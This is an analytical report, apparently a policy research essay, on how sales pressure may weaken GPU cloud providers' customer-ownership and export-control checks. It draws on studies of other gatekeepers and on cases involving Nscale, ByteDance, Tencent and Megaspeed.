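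Subprime lenders rejected about half of all applications on average, and the rate was 3 percentage points lower where the number of competitors was one standard deviation higher. Existing subprime lenders also rejected fewer people when new lenders entered their area. The researchers suggest that small local firms felt forced to match rivals that could borrow more cheaply. In the prime market, where borrowers have good credit records, the number of competitors made no significant difference.

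The published version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (2012), emphasizes growing demand for loans. Its abstract does not mention the number of competitors or the entry of new lenders, so the case for competition as a cause depends more on the 2009 draft. Both versions describe a boom, which is the opposite of a shortage of buyers.

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues explain the boom with a theory about rejected applicants. A lender worries that an applicant has already failed another lender's checks. In a boom, many applicants are new to every lender, so a smaller share are other lenders' rejects and checking is less useful. By the same reasoning, a lender with few new applicants should check more carefully, because a larger share of them have been rejected elsewhere.

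This theory fits the fraud checks that GPU providers run to protect themselves, and a provider might well tighten those when buyers are scarce. It is little help in predicting checks on ownership, which protect other people. A lender checks mainly to avoid losing its own money, but a provider loses nothing by renting to a covered company that pays on time unless the government finds out.

The mortgage data hint that lenders screen less carefully when they do not bear the losses from bad loans. Subprime lenders rejected fewer applicants in areas where lenders sold a larger share of their loans within a year, and the link was stronger after 2003. Other researchers cited by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that loans that were easier to sell defaulted more often. A lender that sells a bad loan passes the loss to the buyer, much as a GPU provider leaves others to bear the harm its tenant causes.

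Very little of this research measures scarcity directly. Bennett and colleagues mention one exception, Staw and Szwajkowski (1975), which found that companies in poorer market environments broke the law more often. The study covered a broad sample of corporations rather than gatekeepers, and the correlation may also reflect struggling industries attracting more investigators or worse managers.

### Where standards held up

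Competition can also hurt a careless firm, because its customers can go elsewhere. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study that found competition deters corporate misconduct. Firms that misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also spent more on safety and had fewer worker injuries.

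Whether competition improves a company's conduct depends on what customers want. Buyers may leave a company that treats them or its workers badly, but a New York driver with a smoking exhaust wants the garage to pass the car on its emissions test anyway, and would leave one that tested it honestly.

Some gatekeepers serve the people who rely on their judgment. Becker and Milbourn point to Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition had good effects among equity analysts, who forecast companies' profits and share prices. The investors who use the forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right. An earlier study of insurance companies' ratings found that they improved when S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. Adding a second agency may do more good than adding a third, and Becker and Milbourn think reputation works best when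 competition is modest.

A bank or government agency that rents chips from a GPU provider may also ask who the other customers are, and a lender may ask which customers the provider's revenue comes from. A provider that wants their business has a commercial reason to keep its ownership checks. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms need not be vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response in those who make it. A neocloud might specialise in hospitals, for example, and then it would lose more from a scandal than from leaving some chips idle. Renting chips to a shell company probably provokes little emotion, since the paperwork looks like any other customer's and the harm is far away.

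The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution, and the auditor sent the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. For particulates, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, but 59 per cent actually did.

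The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each one an auditor and paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because the regulator could now see it.

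Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the experiment is more convincing evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of competition. But they changed several things at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new way of paying from that of the repeated measurements. The arrangement would also be difficult to copy for customer screening. A regulator could assign an auditor to a plant because the plant needed only a report from its auditor. A GPU customer wants the chips, and a regulator could hardly assign customers to providers at random. A government could, however, assign and pay the auditors who inspect providers.

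### How far this applies to GPU rental

GPU rental has the three features that made gatekeepers lenient in these studies. The provider's income comes from the customers it checks, and the harm falls on others, as it does when a polluting car passes its test. A provider that accepts a doubtful customer will also probably go unpunished. Penalties were rare for New York's garages, although cheating was apparently common. The state inspected every garage at least once in 2010, in nearly 7,000 audits, and these audits and complaints together led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, or about one penalty for every forty audits. Lax screening may be harder to detect in GPU rental than in bond rating, because a bad bond eventually defaults but a customer's hidden owner may never be discovered.

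Refusing a customer also costs a GPU provider far more than it cost the gatekeepers in these studies. A garage risked its licence for about $120 a year. In 2008, S&P charged most companies at most 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond, and no single company mattered much to it. The provider with 300 idle H100s gives up about $4.9 million a year by refusing one customer. Since garages cheated for $120, at least some providers would probably accept customers they should refuse when millions are at stake.

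Honest customers may also prefer a provider that checks less. A start-up saves days if its provider skips the questions about shareholders, whereas a driver with a clean car gains nothing from a lenient garage. A provider could therefore shorten its checks to win honest customers, without meaning to let anyone else in. Cloud customers can also shop more widely than car owners, because a developer can rent chips on another continent while a car owner has to drive to the next garage.

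Other differences make providers more careful. Most depend on one chip supplier, Nvidia, which can refuse the next delivery to a company that embarrasses it. None of the garages or lenders had to please a supplier like that. Nvidia's influence should be strongest on providers that hope to keep growing, but it also wants to sell chips, so it may not look very hard at how they screen customers.

A large contract also involves many people, any of whom could report a suspicious tenant, whereas a garage owner can erase a fault code alone in a few minutes. Hourly rental offers little of this protection.

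The penalties also differ. Rating agencies broke no explicit law by being generous, and most of the mortgage lenders simply made bad loans. Only the garages clearly committed an offence, and most of them risked no more than a fine or the loss of a licence. No gatekeeper in these studies faced both a large temptation and the prison sentence that a manager risks for knowingly breaking export law, so the studies cannot show how many GPU providers would knowingly accept a forbidden customer. They are better evidence that a provider would ask fewer questions, because a manager who never learned who owned the customer is harder to convict.

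## How a provider checks a customer, and which checks go first

A provider can weaken its checks without abolishing any of them. It can accept a customer's word instead of a document, raise the order size at which extra checks begin, leave a warning unresolved while the customer keeps working, or check once and never again. A search for a hidden owner is more likely to be weakened than a payment card check, because it delays the sale and mainly protects other people, while the card check protects the provider's own money.

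### One seller's questionnaire

Edgevana sells high-performance computing and has its customers complete a questionnaire before they buy. *Export-compliance KYC* advises them to allow about 15 minutes for it. Customers give their company's legal name, place of incorporation and registered address, and identify anyone who holds 25 per cent or more of it. They also describe the hardware they want, the data centre where it will run and what they will use it for. Someone with legal authority then certifies the answers, and Edgevana reviews the form before clearing the customer to buy.

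The form costs almost nothing. A 15-minute delay costs the provider with 300 idle H100s less than $200 in lost margin. The review takes longer, because an employee may have to compare the answers with company registers, request missing documents and decide what to do about an odd reply. A hurried reviewer can approve the same form in a minute, and an outsider who saw only the questionnaire could not tell how carefully it had been reviewed.

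### Identity and ownership

A provider first checks that the customer exists. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors, which the provider would check against government registers. Substrate, a GPU cloud, requires a passport or driving licence, proof of address, a certificate of incorporation and a selfie in its *Enterprise Verification (KYC/KYB)*, and estimates that the process takes 5 to 10 minutes. These documents show that a company is registered and that a real person opened the account. The check is weaker if the provider accepts typed details instead of documents, or files the documents without checking the register.

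Finding the beneficial owner can take much longer. Egan and Heim expect most companies to have this information ready because their banks also require it, which is probably true of an honest start-up with three shareholders. For a well-funded customer that wants to hide its owner, Heim and colleagues suggest the methods banks use on risky clients, such as commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind the company. A provider with idle chips loses rent while it waits for the report.

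That provider could keep asking who owns the customer but stop checking the answer. It might accept an ownership chart that the customer drew, or give up at the first holding company whose shareholders are not public. A form that asks only about holdings of 25 per cent or more can also miss control by other means. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the remote access rule, instead requires "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the countries concerned.

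### Lists, stated purpose and payment

Comparing names with sanctions and export lists is the cheapest step. Netrouting, a hosting company, checks the name and company name on each account against EU and US lists when the customer signs up, at every order and payment, whenever account details change, and at regular intervals. Staff get involved only when a name resembles a listed one without matching it exactly, and they have to decide whether it is the same person. A provider that wants fewer interruptions can set the software to flag only closer matches, or let staff dismiss flags out of habit. It can also skip checking the names of the customer's owners.

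A customer can write a statement of purpose in a few sentences. The provider can rarely verify it, but can compare it with later use. The statement is less useful when staff accept an answer such as "AI research", which fits almost anything. A provider that is later accused of serving a forbidden customer can also use the signed certificate to show that the customer lied. This protection is limited under US export rules because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A provider with good reason to doubt the certificate therefore cannot simply rely on it.

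Some providers learn a customer's purpose as a by-product of rationing chips. According to Saturn Cloud, a software vendor whose comparison favours neoclouds, Amazon often requires customers who want H100s to explain their use case in a support ticket, and approval takes days to weeks. Self-service customers of neoclouds typically start within minutes. Amazon probably asks mainly to ration scarce chips. If so, it could stop asking when chips are plentiful, and nobody would think of this as relaxing a security check.

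Providers check payments for their own protection. Netrouting compares the billing country on an account with the country of the card or bank account that pays. A mismatch can reveal a stolen card or, occasionally, a customer who is not where it claims to be. Egan and Heim would also treat funding from an unclear source as a warning sign, which the customer might have to explain or lose access. A provider worried about unpaid bills has little reason to do this, because a customer who pays six months in advance removes the credit risk, whoever supplied the money. A provider short of buyers might also offer easier credit, which weakens even the part of the check that protects the provider.

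### Extra checks for large customers

Many schemes reserve the most thorough checks for customers who rent a lot of computing power. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal is the most detailed. It would apply to any company whose chips could let a customer exceed a set number of operations, which in practice meant mainly cloud companies. Egan and Heim left open whether to include hardware suppliers and AI companies that use their own data centres.

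Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold of roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which cost an estimated $50 million. They later supported starting at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to BIS, also recommended that providers report every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might mean that customers there were splitting up larger projects.

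A provider would learn the size of most large orders when it negotiated the contract. For customers who grew gradually, it would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The provider would keep records of whom it accepted and refused, and investigate anyone the customer sublet the chips to. If a customer matched a "high-risk" profile, the provider would report them to a new unit in the US Commerce Department. The profile could include being on a sanctions or export list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing than the leading models normally need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

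Egan and Heim wanted a licence requirement for companies on the Entity List that sought computing above the threshold, and more information about everyone else who crossed it. They did not propose banning all Chinese customers, because they argued that American providers would lose customers and Chinese developers would be pushed towards their own technology.

Two of Egan and Heim's assumptions matter when buyers are scarce. They expected screening to be a light burden partly because the providers with the most advanced chips were also the richest, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Many smaller, heavily indebted neoclouds have since entered the market. They also reasoned that a GPU shortage forced customers to request large clusters in advance, which gave providers time for checks. A provider with idle chips could offer a cluster at once, and the customer might expect to start the same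 week. Egan and Heim's other reason still holds, since a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars normally involves a sales team.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also have missed some customers whom export officials now care about. A company that rents 300 H100s for a year can perform at most about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The remote access rule instead applies when a data centre gives covered companies access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Running at half speed, 760 H100s would take more than eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

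The 300 H100s come to about 4.7 million TPP, so they would not exceed the threshold alone. But Morrison Foerster explains that the rule uses an aggregate figure, which also counts data centres networked to work as one. A provider that rents to several covered companies therefore seems to need a running total, which requires knowing who owns its smaller customers as well as its largest.

A provider that sets its own size threshold for checks can weaken screening by raising it. If the law sets the threshold, the provider still decides in practice which accounts belong to the same customer. Two subsidiaries of one group with separate accounts may each stay below the threshold if nobody connects them.

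### What a provider can see without opening the customer's files

Once the contract has started, the provider can watch how the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what they already collect. All of them need to know which machines a customer has and for how many hours. Providers also record power use and the traffic between machines to find faults, and some record how busy each chip is. They hold customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they connect from.

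Providers generally cannot inspect a customer's code, data or model, but Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably still tell training from inference. A customer can falsify much of its personal information but can hardly alter its bill, which the provider's own systems generate. It might disguise some patterns of power use or traffic, though doing so would probably slow its workload.

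A large training run is recognisable because thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data at regular intervals, with little traffic to the internet. Inference serves outside users, so its traffic and workload usually vary more. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second recordings. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on readings that software can collect from the chips, using more than 1,400 labelled records covering over 100 hours.

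Training is harder to detect from the power use of a whole data centre than from that of one chip on a test bench. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a large training run that shares an electricity meter with smaller training jobs, which add weak signals in the frequency range where an inspector would look for the large run. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in practice. At that rate, a provider with 200 large jobs a month would misjudge about ten of them and might report innocent customers to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also predicts that training and inference will grow more alike, which may make their patterns harder to tell apart.

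None of these measurements shows who owns the customer. A training job draws the same power whether the customer's parent company is in Texas or Shenzhen, so good monitoring cannot make up for a poor ownership check. The nearest substitutes for that check are connections from a country of concern or large data transfers to it, which Egan and Heim list as possible warning signs. But customers can falsify their internet addresses, and many honest companies have staff abroad.

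Monitoring costs little to continue in a slump, because the provider needs the same data for billing and repairs. But comparing that data with the customer's stated purpose takes staff time. If a customer said it would run a finished model but its usage looks like training, an engineer has to notice, and someone has to call the customer and judge the explanation. A provider that cuts staff may keep collecting the data for years without making these checks.

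### When ownership or use changes

During a contract of two or three years, a foreign group may buy the customer, or the customer may pass some of its capacity to another company. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask whether an acceptable use has changed since the chips were installed. Under the remote access rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if covered companies later use them.

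Repeating a list comparison is easy, as Netrouting's practice shows. Repeating the ownership check means asking a paying customer for new documents, and the provider may have to end the contract because of what they show. If the customer with 300 H100s has six months left on its contract, the provider could lose about $3.1 million in margin, assuming that nobody else rents the chips. Skipping the repeat check causes no immediate trouble, because the customer is unlikely to complain and its file still contains the check completed when the customer signed.

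Warnings can remain unresolved in the same way. When a chip supplier asks a foreign data centre about its customers, BIS treats an inadequate answer as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping, National Law Review reports. A data centre's questions to its customers often have no such deadline. An employee can mark a missing document as "requested" and leave it there while the customer uses the chips. Egan and Heim's cut-off at the threshold would prevent this for the largest customers, if it were enforced.

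### No published tests of sign-up checks

No one appears to have published an audit or test of how well GPU providers check new customers, or to have compared their screening in the slump of 2024 and 2025 with their screening in the tighter market of 2026. Such a comparison would be valuable because the same companies had idle chips in the first period and waiting lists in the second.

Auditors do examine some providers for other purposes. Many business customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's internal controls, mainly those that protect customers' systems and data. Spheron, itself a GPU vendor, reports that Vast.ai, RunPod and Crusoe have completed Type II audits, which assess whether the controls worked over a period. RunPod's audit followed about six months of observation and ended in October 2025, when H100 rents were near their lowest. But a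 company can protect its customers' data well without knowing who owns those customers.

SemiAnalysis tests neoclouds from the customer's side for its ClusterMAX ratings. Its staff run benchmarks, simulate hardware failures, and interview customers and providers. The tests measure service quality, and a provider does not score lower for signing customers up quickly.

Proposed regulations differ in how much they would let the government see of a provider's screening. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US providers run an identification programme for foreign customers and send BIS an annual certificate covering themselves and their resellers, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The government would learn from the certificate that a programme exists, but only on the provider's word. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators inspect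 the customer records, usage logs and system settings directly. They could then see how many warnings were still open and when anyone last checked each owner.

Experience in banking suggests that inspection and penalties affect whether firms comply. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

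### Which checks would go first

The ranking below is based on reasoning and puts a check near the top if it delays or endangers a sale, does little to protect the provider's own money, and leaves few signs when staff skip it.

| Exposure to sales pressure | Check | Typical cost | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most) | Re-check of ownership and use | Hours of staff time, and possibly the contract | No sale depends on it, and bad news costs existing revenue |
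| 2 | Beneficial owner | Minutes to weeks | Long delays, and the harm of skipping it falls on others |
| 3 | Extra checks on large orders | Days or weeks | They hold up the most valuable sales |
| 4 | Declared end use | Minutes | The question can stay after staff stop reading the answers |
| 5 | Monitoring during the contract | Mostly automatic, plus staff to follow up | Data collection continues, but follow-up can lapse |
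| 6 | Identity and registration | Minutes | The provider needs to know whom to bill |
| 7 | Payment source | Seconds to days | It protects revenue, though credit terms may loosen |
| 8 (least) | Sanctions and export lists | Seconds, plus staff time for close matches | Cheap, automatic and clearly required |

The order of the top three checks is uncertain. A medium-sized customer might pass with less scrutiny than a very large one, because many people handle a very large contract. In hourly self-service rental, a provider may never have checked ownership, in which case a shortage of buyers can't weaken that check.

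Automatic checks should withstand sales pressure better than those that depend on judgment. Netrouting states that it sets the level of checking for each account by the same rules, "never by who is asking". Under such rules, a salesperson who wants an exception has to persuade someone to change the rule for every customer, which is harder than persuading a colleague to overlook one missing document. The company could still change the rule, but doing so leaves a record.

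The remote access rule may have made foreign data centres that are still buying chips less likely to drop ownership checks early, because poor ownership records can now delay their next delivery.

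## Resellers, subsidiaries and brokers between provider and user

A provider's ownership checks normally cover the company that signs the contract. If that company rents the chips to others, the provider can check it thoroughly and still not know who uses them. Many intermediaries do ordinary work, such as billing in local currency or supporting customers in their own language, but a provider short of buyers has other reasons to want one.

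### What an intermediary offers a provider with idle chips

A reseller can rent a large block of chips in one contract. A provider with 300 idle H100s might otherwise need dozens of small customers to rent them all. The reseller also takes on the sales risk if it promises to pay whether or not it finds users. In return, it wants a discount.

Suppose a reseller offers to rent 300 chips for a year at $2.25 per chip-hour, when customers who rent directly pay $2.65. After avoidable costs of 30 cents per chip-hour, the provider would earn about $5.1 million from the reseller. A provider with a waiting list would earn about $6.2 million by renting directly, so it would refuse the offer for purely commercial reasons. A provider with a one-in-five chance of finding another tenant would earn an average of $1.2 million by refusing, about $3.9 million less than by accepting. Discounted bulk resale is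 therefore most attractive to providers when buyers are scarce.

A reseller might serve a user the law forbids. Suppose the chance of detection is 10 per cent and the provider would lose $50 million if caught. If the provider knows the reseller has such a user, its expected cost is $5 million. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance of such a user, its expected cost is $1 million. When the profit from the sale is between these two figures, the provider refuses in the first case and accepts in the second.

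The provider can also defend itself by saying that it checked its own customer, the reseller. If that defence reduced the loss from $50 million to $20 million, the expected cost would be at most $2 million, and the provider would gain by accepting even if the reseller were certain to be serving a forbidden user. The provider has a reason not to ask the reseller for a list of its users, because asking could destroy the defence. Under US export rules, though, the defence fails if the provider had good reason for doubt, just as a customer's signed certificate does.

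Resellers have drawbacks for the provider too. They may undercut its prices, and a reseller with little money may stop paying when its users leave, which returns the sales risk to the provider. A cautious provider would ask for payment in advance, but once paid, it has less commercial reason to learn more about the reseller.

### What the provider knows in each arrangement

A reseller rents chips under its own name and sells access at its own price. The provider knows the reseller's identity, payments and total use, but learns about the users only if the contract requires the reseller to report them. Nscale, a British neocloud, sells some of its capacity this way. Sacra describes telecom operators as resale channels for Nscale, and Open Innovation AI, a software company, builds Nscale's GPUs into its product. Nscale and Open Innovation AI plan to supply 30,000 GPUs to large Middle Eastern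 businesses over three years, and a business that buys the software may never deal with Nscale.

The provider can learn something about a reseller's customers from usage data. If the whole block of GPUs runs a single training job for weeks, the reseller probably has one large user, and the provider can ask who it is.

A foreign subsidiary belongs to the same group as the user, so the provider needs to find the parent company, which public registers often name. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* used corporate records to trace Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company, to a Cayman Islands holding company and then to Alibaba Group Holding, the Chinese technology group's parent, which is also incorporated in the Cayman Islands. All three companies are registered outside China, so a provider would see the link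 to China only from the location of the group's headquarters.

A broker matches a provider with a customer for a commission. If the provider and customer then sign a contract directly, the provider can check the customer as well as it could without the broker. The broker's description of the customer is a poor substitute for that check, because the broker usually earns its commission only if the deal closes. Providers learn less about customers through marketplaces, which may not pass on the renter's details.

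In a sublet, a customer rents chips for its own use and later rents some of them to someone else. The provider may have checked that customer a year earlier, when there was no other user to ask about. The provider may never learn of the new user unless the contract requires its consent to sublet. The AI developers that tried to resell surplus computing power in late 2026 could create many such arrangements.

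| Arrangement | Who signs with the provider | What the provider normally knows | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's identity, payments and total use | The users and their owners |
| Foreign subsidiary | A company in the user's own group | The subsidiary's name and address | Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Broker | Usually the user | The user's name and payments | The user's owners, independently of the broker |
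| Marketplace | The marketplace or an account holder | An account and its hours | Who controls the account |
| Sublet capacity | The original customer | The original customer's details at signing | Whether someone else now uses the chips |

One rental can combine several of these arrangements. A Singapore subsidiary might rent from a reseller, which rents from a neocloud, and each seller may have checked only its direct customer.

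### Chinese institutions and cloud resellers in 2024

In August 2024, Reuters reported, based on public tender documents, that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology through cloud services, some of them using intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account, bought through a Chinese company, with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

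The Reuters findings are weak evidence of failed checks, because renting those chips was generally legal at the time and the law did not require a check on the user. The organisations were also open about what they wanted, describing it in public documents.

These purchases also did not depend on a shortage of buyers. Amazon had many other customers and little need for a university's $28,000. It sold through intermediaries because that is a normal way to sell cloud services abroad, and a hyperscaler with full data centres could have ended up with the same users.

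### Nscale and ByteDance

Nscale is the closest known case to a new provider that badly needs a customer. In April 2025, when it was less than a year old, it was trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the strength of a pending partnership with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* put the expected contract at $2 billion. ByteDance confirmed the talks but suggested the figure was too high. Nscale offered lenders its chips, data-centre leases and customer contracts as security, so signing a large customer would help it borrow the money to buy the chips.

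On 12 June 2025, Nscale signed a $105 million loan agreement, with Macquarie Bank acting as agent, to finance 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway. Shareholders added $35 million, a quarter of the $140 million total. The loan agreement, which the parties revised that September, names a cloud contract with Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*). The Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary.

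Spring accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. A month after Nscale drew the first part of the loan, it closed a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Nvidia committed to invest more than $660 million. Tom's Hardware credits the ByteDance business with helping Nscale win its later contracts. The timing fits that account, but Microsoft might have signed anyway.

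Nscale had a customer lined up when it bought these chips, so it was not trying to fill idle machines. If it had refused Spring, it would probably not have had the chips or the loan. A young company in that position may find it even harder to refuse an anchor customer than an established company with idle chips does.

The Financial Times reported that the arrangement was legal, as Dina and Tom's Hardware both note. Nscale also knew whom it was serving, so the subsidiary did not deceive it. Nscale had a third party carry out due diligence on both Spring and ByteDance, and Macquarie required it to monitor how Spring used the chips. Nscale also had to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might break US export controls.

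Macquarie's condition complicates the argument that debt weakens screening. A lender loses money if a government shuts down the borrower's main source of income, so it has a reason to insist on checks, but only as far as its loan is at risk. In 2025 US rules allowed the rental, so Macquarie could demand monitoring without asking Nscale to give up the customer. After the rules changed in November 2026, banks paused a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore neocloud that planned to buy chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*.

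The monitoring depended on Nscale, which would have had to report the customer that supplied nearly three quarters of its revenue. The garages in New York faced the same conflict of interest over much smaller sums. Macquarie could have reduced Nscale's conflict by having an independent engineer read the usage data. No public account describes what Nscale reported, so outsiders cannot judge how well the condition worked.

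Outsiders could learn very little. Nscale's prospectus for a New York listing, filed on 18 September 2026, warned investors that the company depended on a few customers but did not name the largest. Spring appeared only in the loan agreement, which Nscale had attached to an earlier draft, and neither document mentioned ByteDance. The lender and the company that did the due diligence knew about ByteDance, but a regulator with only the contract would have seen a Singapore company renting chips in Norway. Compute-based oversight depends on the provider passing on what it knows, which careful customer checks do not ensure.

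Nscale said its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic would reduce Spring's share of revenue to below 20 per cent. Faisal (2026) dates this fall to 2026 in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. A smaller share should make it easier to refuse ByteDance, because Nscale could survive without the money, but the share can fall without ByteDance renting fewer chips. Nscale's largest customer provided 52 per cent of its $140.6 million revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. Nscale did not name that customer either. If it was Spring, ByteDance paid about three times as much in those six months as in all of 2025, even though its share fell from 73 to 52 per cent.

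Nscale's new contracts also have to produce revenue before they can replace its revenue from ByteDance. Rijo (2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*) reports that contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic worth $103.4 billion were in place by November, but that Nscale had no committed financing for the $44.6 billion it needed to build Anthropic's capacity.

Nscale's Chinese business appears to have grown in the meantime. On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had agreed to supply Chinese customers with at least 30 megawatts of capacity, worth about $3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. ByteDance was already using Nscale data centres in Iceland as well as Norway. Tencent, another Chinese technology group, had agreed to rent about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia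 from early 2027. Those chips would take up nearly half of the site's initial 24 megawatts, according to Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*. Nscale had also held talks with Alibaba. Reuters noted in *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA* that it could not immediately verify the report.

If the report is right, Nscale kept selling to Chinese companies after it had won far larger Western contracts. The $3 billion is about 3 per cent of the value of its Microsoft and Anthropic contracts. Either Nscale still needed customers who could pay soon, or it saw the Chinese companies as good customers it could legally serve. The second explanation would also apply when buyers were plentiful, so the case shows why a new provider accepts such a customer but does not establish that a shortage of buyers was necessary for it to do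 so.

The law has since changed to cover both deals. Faisal reports that Nscale must apply for a US licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. About 760 H100s would reach the remote access rule's threshold. Glomfjord has 2,304 B200s, which are more powerful than H100s, so it far exceeds that threshold.

### Moonshot and Tencent

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reportedly used Nvidia chips in Thailand. Little is public about who supplied them or what that supplier asked. According to Faisal, Moonshot had also planned to rent $150 million of Nvidia chips in Indonesia but cancelled after the remote access rule came in. A company hiding behind an intermediary would have had less reason to cancel, so the provider in Indonesia probably knew who Moonshot was.

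Tencent also negotiated directly with Oracle, a hyperscaler rather than a small neocloud with an empty building, for about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia. Hindustan Times reports that Oracle dropped the $7 billion deal under pressure from the Trump administration. Tencent's nationality was public knowledge. Both cases suggest that much Chinese demand reached foreign data centres openly while the law allowed it. Better checks at sign-up would not have stopped these rentals, though they would have produced a record of them.

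### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in South-East Asia, has faced much more serious accusations. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which relays a New York Times investigation of October 2025, reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Within about a year it bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia knew Megaspeed as the buyer, but Megaspeed's customers used the chips.

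Critics accuse Megaspeed of renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. This was not necessarily illegal at the time, but it could have broken US rules if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company, according to 聯合新聞網's summary of the New York Times investigation. Critics also allege that chips physically went to China, which would have needed a US licence whoever arranged it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

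Company records and leaked documents confirm that Megaspeed did business with Alibaba. In June 2024 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, as security for its contractual obligations. The Straits Times found that the pledge was still active in November 2026. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* describes internal Megaspeed records, reviewed by Reuters, of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. One entry showed a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and another showed a $1.52 billion order for 440 more. Both transactions changed an existing agreement for computing services, under which the customer rents capacity rather than buying the chips.

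The records do not identify the final users, and they do not establish that Chinese companies used the chips remotely or that any hardware went to China. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had used Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. The pledge and the deposits are consistent with that claim, but a large customer that pays in advance would also want security.

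Investigators have found grounds for suspicion but have not published proof. US officials visited Speedmatrix's data centre in September 2024 and found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected that the chips might be bound for China but had no firm evidence that any had gone there. Singapore police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating possible breaches of local law. Cherney of Reuters later reported that Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Commerce Department to investigate and that the police inquiry was continuing. According to Crypto News Navigator, in December 2025 Megaspeed was on no US restriction list, and Malaysia's trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations.

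The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026, citing concern that advanced computing equipment might reach unauthorised users. The blacklisting limits whom American companies may supply, but it is not a finding that chips were smuggled. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

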